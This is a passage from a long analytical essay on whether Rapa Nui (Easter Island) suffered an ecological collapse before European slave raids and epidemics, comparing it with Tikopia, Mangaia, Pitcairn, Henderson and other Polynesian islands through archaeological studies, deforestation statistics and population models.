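By 1877 the contrast was far greater, with about 110 people living among more than 900 statues. A newcomer who knew nothing of the raids could easily think that a great civilisation had destroyed itself long before. Most of the priests, who could have corrected him, were dead. The missionaries reported that converts even denied that their ancestors had carved the statues.

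Katherine Routledge began systematically collecting the island's traditions in 1914, half a century after the raids. Stories of war, hunger and whole groups disappearing would fit the 1860s at least as well as the 1600s. Peiser notes that some of her informants placed the wars after Europeans arrived. He also traces the charge of cannibalism to an 1845 story in a French newspaper about an officer who escaped with tooth marks all over his body. No earlier visitor had mentioned the practice.

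The traditional date for the collapse, 1680, rests on weak evidence. Legend describes a battle at a ditch on the Poike peninsula soon after the first settlers came. In the 1950s the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl's team dated charcoal from the ditch to 1676, give or take 100 years, and took it for the remains of a great fire in that battle. They moved the battle to 1680 and made it the end of the statue-building age. Even if the charcoal date is sound, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the fire burned after 1722. Later excavators found traces of roots and plants, and charcoal from a tree hole that dated to the eleventh century, before people settled the island according to current estimates. Peiser argues that Diamond's date comes from Heyerdahl.

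### Genocide or ecocide?

Peiser, a British social scientist, contends that Diamond blames the Rapanui for an extermination of which they were the victims. In his view, the Rapanui had adapted to life without palms and showed no sign of terminal decline in 1722. Europeans then kidnapped them, infected them and drove them off their land. Peiser accuses Diamond of an environmental campaigner's bias, though Peiser later ran the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that opposes much climate policy.

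The dates support Peiser's main point, but some of his other claims conflict with what Cook's expedition found in 1774. He favours the view that carving continued until the slave raids, but Cook found the platforms neglected. Some statues had already fallen by then, 31 years before the *Nancy* came, so the slave raids cannot explain their fall. Peiser also says that other timber was freely available after the palms disappeared, and quotes a suggestion that toromiro trunks could have served as rollers 50 centimetres thick. The toromiro that Cook's officers saw were crooked shrubs no more than seven feet high.

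It is also disputable whether some of what happened was genocide, because the legal definition requires an intent to destroy a people. The raiders wanted labourers, and there is no evidence that anyone spread smallpox deliberately. Dutrou-Bornier did mean to empty the island, but apparently because he wanted the land.

Diamond treats the damage Europeans did as a second disaster, which struck a society that had already collapsed. *Collapse* includes a short account of the kidnappings and epidemics, so Peiser is wrong to say that Diamond ignored this damage. Diamond has not conceded to other critics who blame Europeans. In a 2011 reply quoted in RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*, he said that nearly all other archaeologists working on the island considered Hunt and Lipo's conclusions "transparently wrong".

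The Rapanui could have suffered both a population crash in the 1600s and the later slave raids, so proof of the raids does not refute the crash. But the evidence for the raids is much stronger. We know the months in which they happened, the price of the captives and roughly how many people died. The case for the crash depends on traditions that may describe later events and on a date that came from misread charcoal, and the genetic evidence counts strongly against it. Diamond has a better case for a political and religious change before 1722, since the Birdman cult was replacing the worship of statues, but that change did not depopulate the island.

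Diamond also objects to the word "resilience". Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010) quotes him as saying that it makes no sense to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" if everyone in it ends up dead. That is fair as a general rule, but most Rapanui died or disappeared in the 1860s, and looking after the forest would not have protected them from armed raiders or smallpox.

The islanders had lost nearly all their trees by about 1650, yet about 3,000 people probably still lived there two centuries later. This counts against using Rapa Nui as an example of overshoot that ended in a population crash. A defender of the ecocide thesis could reply that the island would have failed eventually, even if no ships had come. Nobody can test that now, but the society had already survived deforestation for a long time.

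## How did other Polynesian island societies fare?

Most Rapanui seem to have survived the loss of their forest, but we can't tell from one island whether that was normal. The table lists some better-known cases from elsewhere in Polynesia. The islands at the bottom were uninhabited when Europeans reached them. Most of the population figures are rough estimates for the time when Europeans arrived.

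| Island or group | Area (km²) | People | First settled | What happened to the land | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tikopia | 4.6 | about 1,200 | about 800 BCE | tree gardens replaced the forest | inhabited |
| Mangaia | 52 | about 3,000 | by the 1000s | bare hills, heavy erosion | inhabited, often at war |
| Mangareva and its neighbours | about 30 | a few thousand | between 950 and 1200 | little forest left | inhabited, often at war |
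| Tonga | about 750 | tens of thousands | about 950 BCE | farmland and tree crops | a large chiefdom |
| Hawai'i | about 16,600 | 200,000 to 800,000 | between 1000 and the 1200s | lowland forest cleared | several kingdoms |
| Pitcairn | 4.5 | unknown | probably 1000–1200 | partly deforested and eroded | empty by 1790 |
| Henderson | 37 | unknown, but few | about 1050 | burned, with many birds lost | empty by about 1600 |
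| Nihoa | 0.7 | perhaps 100 | by about 1400 | terraced for crops | empty, perhaps from the 1600s |

Tikopia and Pitcairn are almost the same size. People have lived on Tikopia for nearly 3,000 years, but the Polynesians on Pitcairn left or died out within about 700 years.

### Tikopia's tree gardens

Tikopia is a volcanic island in the south-east Solomon Islands. Its people speak a Polynesian language, although the island is well west of the Polynesian triangle. It has about 260 people per square kilometre, compared with 18 on Rapa Nui if 3,000 people lived there in 1722. The anthropologist Raymond Firth lived on Tikopia in 1928 and 1929, and the archaeologists Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen excavated it in 1977 and 1978. *Stable Isotopic Evidence for Nutrient Rejuvenation and Long-Term Resilience on Tikopia Island* (Swift, Kirch and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the excavated bones using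 newer dates.

People have lived on Tikopia continuously for 3,000 years, but its history is more disrupted than writers suggest when they credit a single society with managing the island well throughout. The first settlers probably came from the west, from the Solomons or the Bismarck Islands. From about 100 to 1200 CE, the islanders used pots imported from Vanuatu. Polynesians probably arrived only after 1200, and oral tradition includes accounts of Tongan invaders. The Polynesian society that Firth described may therefore have been no older than the one on Rapa Nui.

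Tikopia's early settlers did much the same damage as settlers elsewhere. They burned forest to make gardens and ate large numbers of seabirds and turtles. Turtle bones disappear from the deposits after about 100 CE. Soil washed down from the hills, but it settled near the shore and made good farmland. This soil and a fall in sea level enlarged the island from about 3.3 to 4.6 square kilometres, while the reef flats where people fished shrank.

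Over several centuries around 1200, the islanders gave up burning. Charcoal gradually disappears from the soil of the main garden area, and less sediment arrives from the slopes. The islanders replaced short-lived clearings with what Firth called orchard gardens, where tall trees such as coconut and breadfruit grow above smaller trees, with root crops in the shade below. The gardens are layered like a forest, but people can eat or use most of what grows in them. Nearly all the available land is now cultivated or fallow.

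Swift and colleagues looked for the effect of this change in the bones and teeth of 119 rats and pigs. Seabird droppings are rich in a rare, heavy form of nitrogen, which plants take up from the soil and pass on to the animals that eat them. The middle columns give the average level of heavy nitrogen in the bones and teeth, in parts per thousand above the level in air.

| Period | Heavy nitrogen in rats | Heavy nitrogen in pigs | Bird bones found |
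|---|---|---|---|
| 800 BCE–100 CE | 13.2 | 9.7 | 237 |
| 100–1200 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 26 |
| 1200–1800 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 86 |

Swift and colleagues conclude that clearing and hunting cut off the supply of droppings, and that seabirds partly returned once the tree gardens had restored some forest cover. They know of no other Pacific island with a recovery like this.

The evidence for the recovery is better than the evidence for the decline. Heavy nitrogen in animals increases by 3 to 5 parts per thousand with each step up the food chain. The early drop in rats is 3.8, so they may simply have been eating fewer seabird chicks. Their carbon changed at the same time, which fits that explanation. After 1200, heavy nitrogen rose again in both rats and pigs while the rats' carbon hardly changed, which suggests that the soil had changed. But the method identifies the source of nitrogen, not the amount, so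 it cannot show that harvests improved.

Tikopia does not meet the study's strict definition of sustainable farming, which requires that farming never deplete the soil. Swift and colleagues call the island resilient because its people seem to have noticed the depletion and changed how they farmed. The tree gardens do not protect against every danger. Cyclone Zoe flattened every building in 2002 and stripped away topsoil, although nobody died. After severe storms, the islanders have needed food from outside.

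The Tikopians also got rid of their pigs. They kept more pigs after 1200, but pig bones disappear from the most recent deposits. In *Collapse*, Diamond describes this as a deliberate decision, taken around 1600, because pigs dug up gardens and ate food that people could have eaten. It may well have been deliberate, but it doesn't show that the Tikopians were unusually wise. Pigs are probably a luxury on a small, crowded island, and Kirch pointed out in 2001 that they also vanished from Mangaia and Mangareva, where people and the land fared much worse.

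### How the Tikopians limited their numbers

Firth's *We, the Tikopia* (1936) describes a society that worried openly about having too many people to feed. Couples practised withdrawal, women had abortions, and custom discouraged younger brothers from marrying. Parents who thought their gardens could not support another child sometimes smothered it at birth. Young men put to sea in canoes with little chance of reaching land, some for adventure and others because they were in disgrace or had no land to inherit.

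In the traditions that islanders told Firth, their ancestors wiped out one rival group and later drove another into the ocean. Diamond links the killing to a natural change in the coastline, which turned a saltwater bay into a brackish lake and ruined its shellfish beds. According to Kirch and Yen, the bay closed sometime after the first European contact in 1606. Tikopia's orchards fed a population that the islanders kept down partly by killing infants and sending men to their deaths, though people who present the island as a model for the planet tend to focus on the orchards.

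The customs probably did limit population growth. After missionaries and colonial officials discouraged them, the population grew from about 1,300 in 1929 to about 1,750 in 1952, or 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate it would have doubled in just over 50 years. Two cyclones then brought famine, and the government had to ship in food. Since then, many Tikopians have moved to other parts of the Solomon Islands. Emigration is a far gentler way to relieve the pressure, but it is possible only when people have somewhere else to live.

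In Brander and Taylor's model, the tree gardens raised the resource's regrowth rate, and the limits on births weakened the link between a good harvest and a larger population. Both changes make overshoot less likely. Nobody knows how old the customs limiting births are, because they leave no trace in the ground. They may be as old as the first tree gardens, or they may be a later response to crowding.

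### Mangaia and Mangareva

Mangaia, in the southern Cook Islands, is eleven times the size of Tikopia but much harder to farm. A wall of raised coral limestone surrounds old volcanic hills whose soil had lost most of its nutrients long before anyone arrived. When settlers burned the forest on these hills, little grew back except ferns and scrub. Soil eroded from the hills settled in the valley bottoms, where the islanders grew irrigated taro, a starchy root crop. Kirch estimated that this taro land covered only about 2 per cent of the island, roughly one square kilometre.

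Kirch and his colleagues excavated a large rock shelter called Tangatatau and found evidence that the islanders' diet worsened over time. The early layers contain many bones of native birds, most of which later died out on the island. The later layers contain fewer birds, smaller shellfish and many cooked rats. They also contain broken and burnt human bones, which Kirch took as evidence of cannibalism. Traditions collected by a nineteenth-century missionary, William Wyatt Gill, describe about forty battles, after which the winning chief divided the taro land among his supporters.

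The evidence for hunger and violence is stronger here than on Rapa Nui, because the bones provide some independent support for the stories. Even so, people never abandoned the island. Missionaries found about 3,000 people there in the early nineteenth century, or nearly 60 per square kilometre, which is three times the density on Rapa Nui.

The estimated timing has changed since Kirch's first account. Charcoal and pollen in lake mud had suggested that people began clearing Mangaia's forest more than 2,000 years ago. Molle and Hermann (2018), in *Pitcairn before the Mutineers*, review newer evidence that people were on the island by the eleventh century. If nobody was there earlier, the oldest charcoal came from natural fires or its dates are too early, and the islanders did most of the damage within a few centuries.

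Mangareva is the largest of the Gambier Islands, at the south-eastern end of French Polynesia. Its first settlers hunted seabirds and brought rats, and people lived there continuously from about 1200 at the latest. By 1825, when a British expedition under Frederick Beechey visited, grass covered most of the hills and the islanders travelled on log rafts instead of large canoes. They lived on fish and on breadfruit, which they fermented in pits to preserve it. Chiefs were almost constantly at war, and the losers often had to go into exile.

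Mangareva still had a few thousand people in 1825, after at least six centuries of habitation, though a visitor then might have concluded that it was close to collapse. Its population fell steeply later in the nineteenth century, after missionaries and new diseases had arrived.

### Hawai'i and Tonga

People on large islands had more room for error. In Hawai'i, farmers irrigated taro in the wet valleys, built walled fishponds along the coast and laid out large systems of dry fields on the sheltered slopes. *Garden Offerings in the Kona Field System, Hawai'i Island* (McCoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of farming in one upland district to about 1400. By around 1600 four powerful kingdoms had emerged, each with a ruler considered divine.

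McCoy and colleagues think the population peaked at about that time and that the risk of food shortages may have been greater than ever. Commoners lost their rights to hold land, and rulers collected surplus food as a tax at the yearly harvest festival. The number of new temples rose sharply between about 1550 and 1700.

Under this pressure, Hawai'i became more complex, at the commoners' expense, rather than collapsing politically. In the HANDY model, a society eventually collapses if its elites take too much food, but these kingdoms had existed for only about 180 years when Cook arrived in 1778, so we can't tell whether they would have lasted. Swift and colleagues cite research finding that centuries of farming had already depleted soil nutrients in two dryland field systems, at Kohala on Hawai'i Island and Kahikinui on Maui. The farmers would have had to restore these nutrients to keep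 their yields indefinitely.

Tonga is a better test of endurance. Its people had lived there for about 2,500 years when the first Europeans came in 1616, and a line of paramount chiefs drew tribute from a large part of the archipelago and sent expeditions well beyond it. *Historical Ecology of Tonga since European Contact* credits fertile soils and a sustainable mix of trees and crops, and notes that European visitors in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries described well-kept gardens. It also presumes that the population fluctuated only slightly around some optimum for a long time. The gardens are weak evidence for this, because they would have looked the same whether or not the population had crashed a thousand years earlier.

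Tongans also destroyed wildlife. In 2002 David Steadman, Gregory Pregill and David Burley reported that the first settlers had wiped out a giant iguana and many kinds of bird, apparently within a century or two. Settlers did similar damage all over the Pacific, and even the societies that survived very rarely left their islands unharmed. In 2013 Richard Duncan and colleagues estimated that the settlement of the remote islands drove close to 1,000 species of land bird extinct, not counting perching birds, the group that includes songbirds.

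### The islands that Europeans found empty

When the mutineers from HMS *Bounty* landed on Pitcairn in January 1790, they found growing breadfruit, taro and paper mulberry, and stone temples with statues, but no people. Pitcairn is one of the "mystery islands", along with Norfolk Island, Raoul in the Kermadecs, Pitcairn's neighbour Henderson, and several coral islands near the equator.

Molle and Hermann list at least three temples on Pitcairn, with burials, and argue that nobody would have put so much work into a place they only visited. The island also had some of the region's best stone for making adzes. Yet archaeologists have made only one intensive study there, in 1965, and it produced only a preliminary report. There are two radiocarbon dates, both from an adze workshop that people were probably using by the fourteenth century.

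Henderson's settlement is much better dated, but the island was a far worse place to live. It is raised limestone with few pockets of soil, and its people lived in caves and rock shelters along the coast. Weisler found in *Henderson Island prehistory* (1995) that they burned large areas for gardens, hunted sea turtles and wiped out several kinds of bird. Molle and Hermann estimate that the settlers arrived in about 1050 and disappeared in about 1600. They lasted some 550 years, slightly longer than the Rapanui had lived on Easter Island when the Dutch arrived.

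Nihoa and Necker (Mokumanamana in Hawaiian), which lie north-west of the main Hawaiian Islands, are far smaller still. Together they have more than 140 archaeological sites. The National Park Service's *Archeology of the "Mystery Islands" Nihoa and Mokumanamana* (2023) explains that people probably lived on Nihoa all year round and helped to supply the temples on Necker. Kikiloi (2012), in *Kūkulu manamana*, argues that Hawaiian chiefs made Necker a centre of ritual power and sustained both islands with timber, stone and other supplies brought by canoe.

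Necker never had a permanent settlement, according to McCoy and colleagues. People on Nihoa depended on support from Hawai'i, and McCoy and colleagues think they left when voyages became less frequent. Neither island fits the usual account of a colony that used up its own resources.

It is not certain when people left the two islands. Islanders placed pieces of fresh coral at temples, and uranium dating can often date these to within a few years. The latest of 36 dated pieces from Nihoa comes from about 1606. Kikiloi, who collected the coral dates, nevertheless concludes that people used the two islands continuously until about 1815. McCoy and colleagues found that coral offerings also stopped in upland gardens on Hawai'i Island by about 1635, which they attribute to new religious rules because the farmers clearly stayed. The same could have happened on Nihoa, with people staying after they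 stopped offering coral.

### Why did the settlements end?

Anderson argued in *No Meat on that Beautiful Shore* (2001) that the settlers ran out of wild food. Many of the empty islands lie in the subtropics, where the sea is too cool for rich coral reefs but too warm for the seasonal abundance of temperate waters. The settlers lived well on seabirds, fish and shellfish until they had eaten most of them, and the land was too poor for farming to replace the lost food.

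This is overshoot in the plain sense, and it fits Henderson well but not Pitcairn. Pitcairn's soil was fertile, archaeologists have found no extinctions there, and the mutineers could eat from trees that earlier settlers had planted. The island was partly deforested and eroded by then, but the remaining edible plants make it unlikely that the earlier settlers simply ran out of food. Leppard (2016), in *Between Deterministic and Random Process in Prehistoric Pacific Island Abandonment*, objects more generally that people stayed on Rapa Nui and the Chatham Islands, even though those environments were probably fragile too.

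Weisler puts more weight on trade. In *The Settlement of Marginal Polynesia* (1994), he described voyaging as a "vital link" that sustained small populations on poor islands. He matched the chemistry of stone tools to their quarries and showed that fine basalt and volcanic glass from Pitcairn had reached both Mangareva and Henderson. Oven stones, useful plants and pearl shell for fish hooks came the other way from Mangareva. People probably found husbands and wives on these voyages too. Weisler suggests that Mangareva's chiefs became preoccupied with their own wars and stopped trading with the Pitcairn group.

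The exchange stopped. No stone from Pitcairn has been found on another island in a context later than about 1450, and people on Henderson began making adzes from giant clam shells and hooks from a poorer local shell. But they went on living there for about another 150 years. Molle and Hermann infer from the style of Pitcairn's temples and its better soil that people may have stayed there longer, until the seventeenth or early eighteenth century, but nothing dates its last inhabitants directly. Losing trade was therefore not fatal in itself, though it may have left the islanders without help when something else went wrong.

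Diamond connects the two ideas by proposing that Mangarevans had cut down the trees they needed for ocean-going canoes. If so, deforestation on one island helped to doom people on two others. But Pitcairn had fine timber, and several archaeologists think people went there specifically to build canoes. Its inhabitants could presumably have sailed the 400 kilometres or so to Mangareva, unless they had lost the skill or expected a hostile welcome. They quite possibly did expect hostility, since in Mangarevan tradition a chief sailed with 500 warriors to conquer an island that was probably Pitcairn.

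A small, isolated group can die out by chance, because a run of sons, a capsized canoe or a bad fever can leave too few people to carry on. Chance in births alone, however, is a serious threat only when the group is very small. Suppose each woman has on average one daughter who survives to adulthood, with the usual random variation. If 25 women live on an island, the chance that all their female lines die out within five generations, or about 150 years, is around 1 in 2,400. With only five women, it is about 1 in 5. Rules against marrying relatives would raise the risk, since a young person might find no permitted partner. Even so, something probably had to shrink the population before chance could end it.

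Leppard similarly suggests that populations on poor islands grew quickly, depleted the wildlife and then declined, by which time they had let their links with other islands lapse. Almost any misfortune could then have wiped out such a small population. On this view, luck partly determined which islands emptied.

Leppard considers two misfortunes in particular. One is a cooler and drier climate after about 1300, though other archaeologists dispute how widespread it was. The long drought that Stein and colleagues found on Rapa Nui, from about 1550 to 1720, would coincide with the end of settlement on Henderson and perhaps on Pitcairn. Water is scarce on Pitcairn, so drought is a good candidate for the cause there, but nobody has yet found a rainfall record from the island to confirm it.

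Leppard's other suggestion, disease brought from Europe or Asia, fits the dates badly. The latest dates Leppard gives for Norfolk and Raoul are around 1500, before Magellan crossed the Pacific, and no European is known to have reached Hawai'i until 1778. The latest fire to be dated is usually not the last one people lit, so they may have stayed on Norfolk and Raoul for some decades more. Even then, they would have had to catch a European disease from neighbours who had probably never met a European.

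Norfolk Island had one known prehistoric settlement, which Anderson and White (2001), in *Prehistoric settlement on Norfolk Island and its Oceanic context*, date to about the thirteenth or fourteenth century. They state that the reasons for its end are unknown.

It is also unclear how many of these people died on their islands and how many sailed away. The mutineers' descendants on Pitcairn later cleared trees and lost soil too, and suffered a drought in 1853. Three years later the whole community, nearly 200 people, sailed to Norfolk Island with their belongings. An archaeologist who found only the ruins might wrongly suspect a catastrophe.

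### How many islands failed?

Leppard names 13 mystery islands, and Molle and Hermann give about 25. There is no agreed figure for how many islands Polynesians settled in all, but adding up those inhabited when Europeans arrived, archipelago by archipelago, gives very roughly 180, nearly half of them in Tonga and the Tuamotu atolls. On these figures, people had disappeared from between 1 in 15 and 1 in 8 of the islands they settled.

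The share that failed depends heavily on what one counts. Most of the empty islands were very small or very dry, so they held only a tiny fraction of all Polynesians. Hawai'i alone had far more people than all of them together could have fed. But Tonga's dozens of islands were in constant contact, so they are hardly independent successes. Counting whole archipelagos instead would make failure look more common, because the Pitcairn group, the Kermadecs and several groups near the equator had lost their entire populations.

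Neither way of counting measures overshoot. Necker is on both lists of mystery islands although nobody settled there permanently, and Nihoa may have lost its people because chiefs lost interest in it. Henderson is the only island on either list with good evidence that people ran down their food supply before they disappeared. They also miss any decline that left survivors on an island. Mangaia could have lost half its people in the 1500s and still count as a success, because nobody has yet reconstructed its population as DiNapoli's and Moreno-Mayar's teams have for Rapa Nui.

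## Why did some islands keep their people and forests while others did not?

Tikopia kept its people while Pitcairn, almost as large, lost them, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers have proposed that some islands had more forgiving soil and weather, that some societies managed their resources better, and that some could count on help from neighbours. They have tested the environmental explanation most thoroughly, though only for forest loss.

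### Forests on 69 islands

Rolett and Diamond compared 81 sites on 69 islands, from Yap in the west to Rapa Nui in the east and from Hawai'i to New Zealand. They scored deforestation at each site from 1 (none) to 5 (almost complete), using early European visitors' descriptions. They also scored how far people had replaced native forest with introduced trees, such as breadfruit. Where one side of an island was much wetter than the other, they scored the two sides separately. They looked for links between these scores and nine features of the islands.

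Neighbouring islands often have similar climates and closely related peoples, so the 81 sites are not independent of one another. If one group of voyagers took a habit of burning forest to ten islands, a feature those islands happened to share might seem to be the cause of their deforestation. This is known as Galton's problem. *Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands* (Atkinson, Coomber and colleagues, 2016) re-tested the nine features on 67 of the islands. To address the problem, it used a family tree of the islanders' languages as a stand-in for ancestry and allowed for the distances between sites.

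| Feature | Why it might matter | Deforestation, 2004 | Deforestation, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rain | trees grow back faster, fires are rarer | less | less (the strongest link) |
| Greater height | mountains catch rain and dust, and streams carry nutrients down | less, if area is left out | less |
| Greater isolation | fewer chances to trade, raid or emigrate | more | more |
| Higher latitude | cooler weather slows growth | more | more, until farming methods are included |
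| Volcanic ash | renews soil nutrients | less | less with moderate ash, unclear with heavy ash |
| Larger area | more kinds of tree, more land out of reach | less | unclear |
| Dust from Asia | renews soil nutrients | linked only to replacement | unclear |
| Greater age | rain has washed out nutrients for longer | linked only to replacement | unclear |
| Raised coral rock (*makatea*) | little soil, and hard to walk on | linked only to replacement | unclear |

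Rainfall, height, isolation, latitude and moderate ash account for about 69 per cent of the variation in deforestation, a large share for such rough data. If Atkinson and colleagues used natural logarithms, halving an island's rainfall raises its expected deforestation score by about half a point on the five-point scale. Ten more degrees of latitude add about 0.2 points.

The evidence on soil nutrients is weaker. If ash protects forests by fertilising them, heavy ash should protect them at least as well as moderate ash, but the estimated effect of heavy ash is only about a third of that of moderate ash and could be zero. The nine features also leave out how long people had lived on an island and how many lived there.

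Occasional droughts can also do damage that average rainfall figures don't show. In *Land use, fire, and climate contributed to deforestation on the Pacific Islands*, Roos, Field and Dudgeon (2023) studied 7,000 years of charcoal and soil carbon from the dry side of Viti Levu, Fiji's largest island. Fires were small and grassland scarce until people arrived about 3,000 years ago, and then both increased sharply. But the increases also match periods of more frequent El Niño drought, and similar changes happened across the region. People probably lit many of the fires, and drought helped them spread.

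### Why Rapa Nui was vulnerable

Rapa Nui is remote, fairly low and dry by Pacific standards, and cool because it lies at 27° south. RNZ's *Deforestation played greater part in downfall of Easter Island culture* (2004) reports that it ranked third from the bottom among the 69 islands for soil quality, humidity and volcanic ash. According to University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH Anthropologist Examines Deforestation Across the Pacific*, Rolett and Diamond's model rates Rapa Nui, Nihoa and Necker as the most vulnerable islands, and all three lost their forests completely. The match is good, but Rapa Nui was one of the sites used to fit the model, so its result is not an independent prediction.

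Later fieldwork has confirmed part of this picture. *Settlement of Rapa Nui May Have Been Doomed* (Eos, 2021) describes how the soil scientist Oliver Chadwick searched the island's soil for mica, quartz and rare earth minerals, which do not occur in its volcanic rock. Hawaiian soils contain them because wind carries dust there from Asia, but Chadwick found virtually none on Rapa Nui. The lack of dust would have made the soil poorer, although Atkinson and colleagues found no clear link between dust and deforestation across the Pacific.

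Patrick Kirch thinks Diamond overlooked another source of nutrients. In a comment published alongside de Menocal and Cook (2005) in *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse*, he points out that more than 20 species of seabird once nested on Rapa Nui. Their droppings fertilised the forest, as seabird droppings did on Tikopia, until Rapa Nui's settlers killed nearly all the birds. If Kirch is right, the settlers were partly responsible for the island's poor environment.

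These findings support Brander and Taylor's general idea that slow regrowth made Rapa Nui fragile, but they do not show that the slow-growing palm was the cause, because rain and warmth affect every kind of tree.

### Losing trees and losing people

Rolett and Diamond scored islands only on the loss of trees, not of people. They also left out six islands that they classified as having no permanent settlement before Europeans came. These included Pitcairn and Henderson, two of the best-known cases of a vanished population.

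The two outcomes do not always go together. This table shows how some islands looked when Europeans first described them:

| | People still there | People gone |
|---|---|---|
| Many trees | Tonga, Tikopia | Norfolk, Pitcairn (partly cleared) |
| Few or no trees | Rapa Nui, Mangareva | Nihoa |

Cook found Norfolk Island thickly wooded in 1774, but its known settlement had ended centuries earlier, so some of the forest may have grown back. Even so, islanders could evidently survive the loss of their forest, or disappear from an island that still had useful trees.

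Rapa Nui lost its forest centuries before it lost most of its people, and the two losses had separate causes, as Hunt and Lipo argue in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "ecocide"* (2009). Low rainfall and poor soil may explain why the island had no forest in 1722, but they cannot explain why it had only 110 people in 1877.

Irrigation, mostly for taro, may sometimes have helped people and harmed the forest. Atkinson and colleagues found that sites relying on it scored about half a point higher for deforestation, after allowing for the environment. They suggest that irrigated fields fed more people, who then cleared more land. If so, deforestation might sometimes be a sign of successful farming. Rolett had suggested that irrigation would instead spare trees, because it produces more food from less land.

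### Rules for sharing a forest

Erickson and Gowdy (2000), in *Resource Use, Institutions, and Sustainability*, attribute the difference between Tikopia and Easter Island largely to institutions, the rules and customs people live by. They added man-made capital, such as tools and buildings, to the predator–prey equations. They found that investing in capital does not necessarily prevent boom and bust, but that conserving resources and adapting institutions can be critical for keeping a population stable.

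This shows only that better customs could have produced the difference. Erickson and Gowdy assumed that Easter Island had overshot and collapsed, but it now looks doubtful that its population did. Akhavan and Yorke cite the comparison and call the two islands' environments similar, but Tikopia is a young volcanic island only 12 degrees from the equator. Breadfruit and coconuts grow well there but would have struggled on Easter Island, so the Rapanui could not simply have copied Tikopia's tree gardens.

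The political scientist Elinor Ostrom set out what good institutions might look like in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied mountain pastures in Switzerland, village commons in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some of which local people had managed for centuries. The long-lasting systems tended to meet these conditions:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
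- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit share the costs.
- Most users can help to change the rules.
- Users, or people who answer to them, check that others obey.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside authorities let users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups run local matters within a wider organisation.

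A small island meets some of these conditions almost automatically, because its boundaries are obvious and neighbours can easily watch one another. But enforcing the rules does not protect the forest if they allow too much felling. In Brander and Taylor's model, the forest shrinks so slowly that people might not notice the loss, even if everyone obeyed the rules.

### Are middling islands the worst managed?

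Diamond (2000), in *Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies*, credits Kirch with the argument that an island's size affects how its people can manage conservation. On a small island such as Tikopia, everyone can see what is happening to the whole island, so people can agree on conservation from the bottom up. A large island or island group with a central government, such as Tonga, can impose it from the top down. A medium-sized island may be too big for the first approach and too small for the second.

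The argument is plausible, but Diamond's own examples fit it poorly. He lists Mangaia, at 52 square kilometres, among the islands that declined, and Rarotonga, at 67, among those that flourished. Tahiti, one of the largest islands in Polynesia, also flourished, although rival chiefs divided it until after Europeans arrived. Pitcairn was small enough for everyone to see the whole island, but its people disappeared. Ostrom's last condition suggests that middling islands could avoid decline too, because each valley could manage its own land within a looser alliance.

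The statistical studies cannot settle whether medium-sized islands did worst. Atkinson and colleagues found no clear link between area and deforestation, but they tested only for a steady rise or fall. If small and large islands did well and medium-sized ones did badly, the two trends could cancel out. A proper test would allow for a dip in the middle, for example by adding the square of log area to the model.

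### Does it matter who owns the land?

Atkinson and colleagues tested some ideas about land ownership. One, drawn from Ostrom, is that elites manage land badly because they know little about it and do not depend on it directly. Another is that elites can afford to plan ahead because their immediate needs are met. The team recorded whether individuals, elites or neither owned land in each society.

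The estimated effect of elite ownership on deforestation was close to zero, but the true effect could be nearly half a point in either direction, about as large as the effect of halving the rainfall. So ownership may still have mattered.

Introduced trees replaced more of the native forest where elites owned the land, apparently because these societies relied more on tree crops. This is consistent with the idea that elites have the means to wait for a tree to bear fruit. Powerful families may also have seized land because its orchards were valuable.

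### Telling good rules from good land

The effects of good institutions are hard to separate from those of good land because people choose institutions that suit their land. Diamond recognised that some cultural differences might arise only in certain environments. Irrigation, for example, needs running water, and orchards need a climate where the trees will fruit.

Brander and Taylor's equations suggest one way to distinguish the islands that kept their people and forests from those that did not. I changed one value at a time and calculated the levels at which the population and the stock of forest and soil would eventually settle.

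| Change | Stock | Population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,250 | 4,790 |
| Forest regrows twice as fast | 6,250 | 9,580 |
| Customs lower population growth by 0.2 percentage points a year | 7,500 | 3,750 |

Better land supports more people but leaves the stock unchanged, because the extra people use up the extra growth. Limits on births leave a larger stock and fewer people. Tikopia had about 14 times as many people per square kilometre as Rapa Nui, so it looks more like the case with better land (second row) than the case with limited births (third row), and limits on births cannot be the whole explanation. But Tikopia's tree gardens would also raise the regrowth rate, and we cannot tell from population density how much of the benefit came from the soil and how much from the gardeners.

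The equations may also omit something important about forests. They imply that faster regrowth does not change the forest stock in the long run, yet rainfall is the best predictor of how much forest real islands kept. Many islands may still have been changing when Europeans arrived, so the long-run result may not apply to them. Farmers also burned trees to clear land, which the model does not represent separately.

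Better evidence would come from places where either the people or the land stayed the same. Rolett and Diamond scored the wet and dry sides of 13 islands separately. People on both sides usually shared a language and many customs, so a consistent difference between the sides would point to the environment. Evidence that institutions mattered could come from a single island whose people changed their rules. Tikopia is the best candidate, since some forest cover and seabirds returned after its people gave up burning. Even there, new settlers arrived and the coastline changed at around the same time.

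Researchers could also look for islands that kept more forest than their rainfall, height and isolation would predict, and then check whether their people had unusual rules. They would have to find evidence of the rules without using the state of the forest, or the argument would be circular. That is difficult for societies without writing, because archaeologists can find a boundary wall but rarely evidence of a penalty for crossing it.

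### Neighbours as insurance

Friendly neighbours can send food after a cyclone, take in refugees or provide husbands and wives. Suppose an island has a disastrous harvest one year in ten. If its neighbour has bad harvests equally often but independently, both islands fail together about once in a century. If half of each island's bad years come from a drought that hits them both, they fail together about once in 20 years. El Niño droughts affect large parts of the Pacific, so the most useful partner was probably far enough away to have different weather, which made the voyage more dangerous.

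Canoes also limited how much food islanders could send. If each person needs about a tonne of sweet potatoes a year, feeding 1,000 people for three months takes 250 tonnes, and a large voyaging canoe could carry only a few tonnes. Thirty people would need about 7.5 tonnes for the same period, which a few voyages could deliver. Exchange could therefore save a tiny settlement like Henderson's, but a larger society would have had to send people away.

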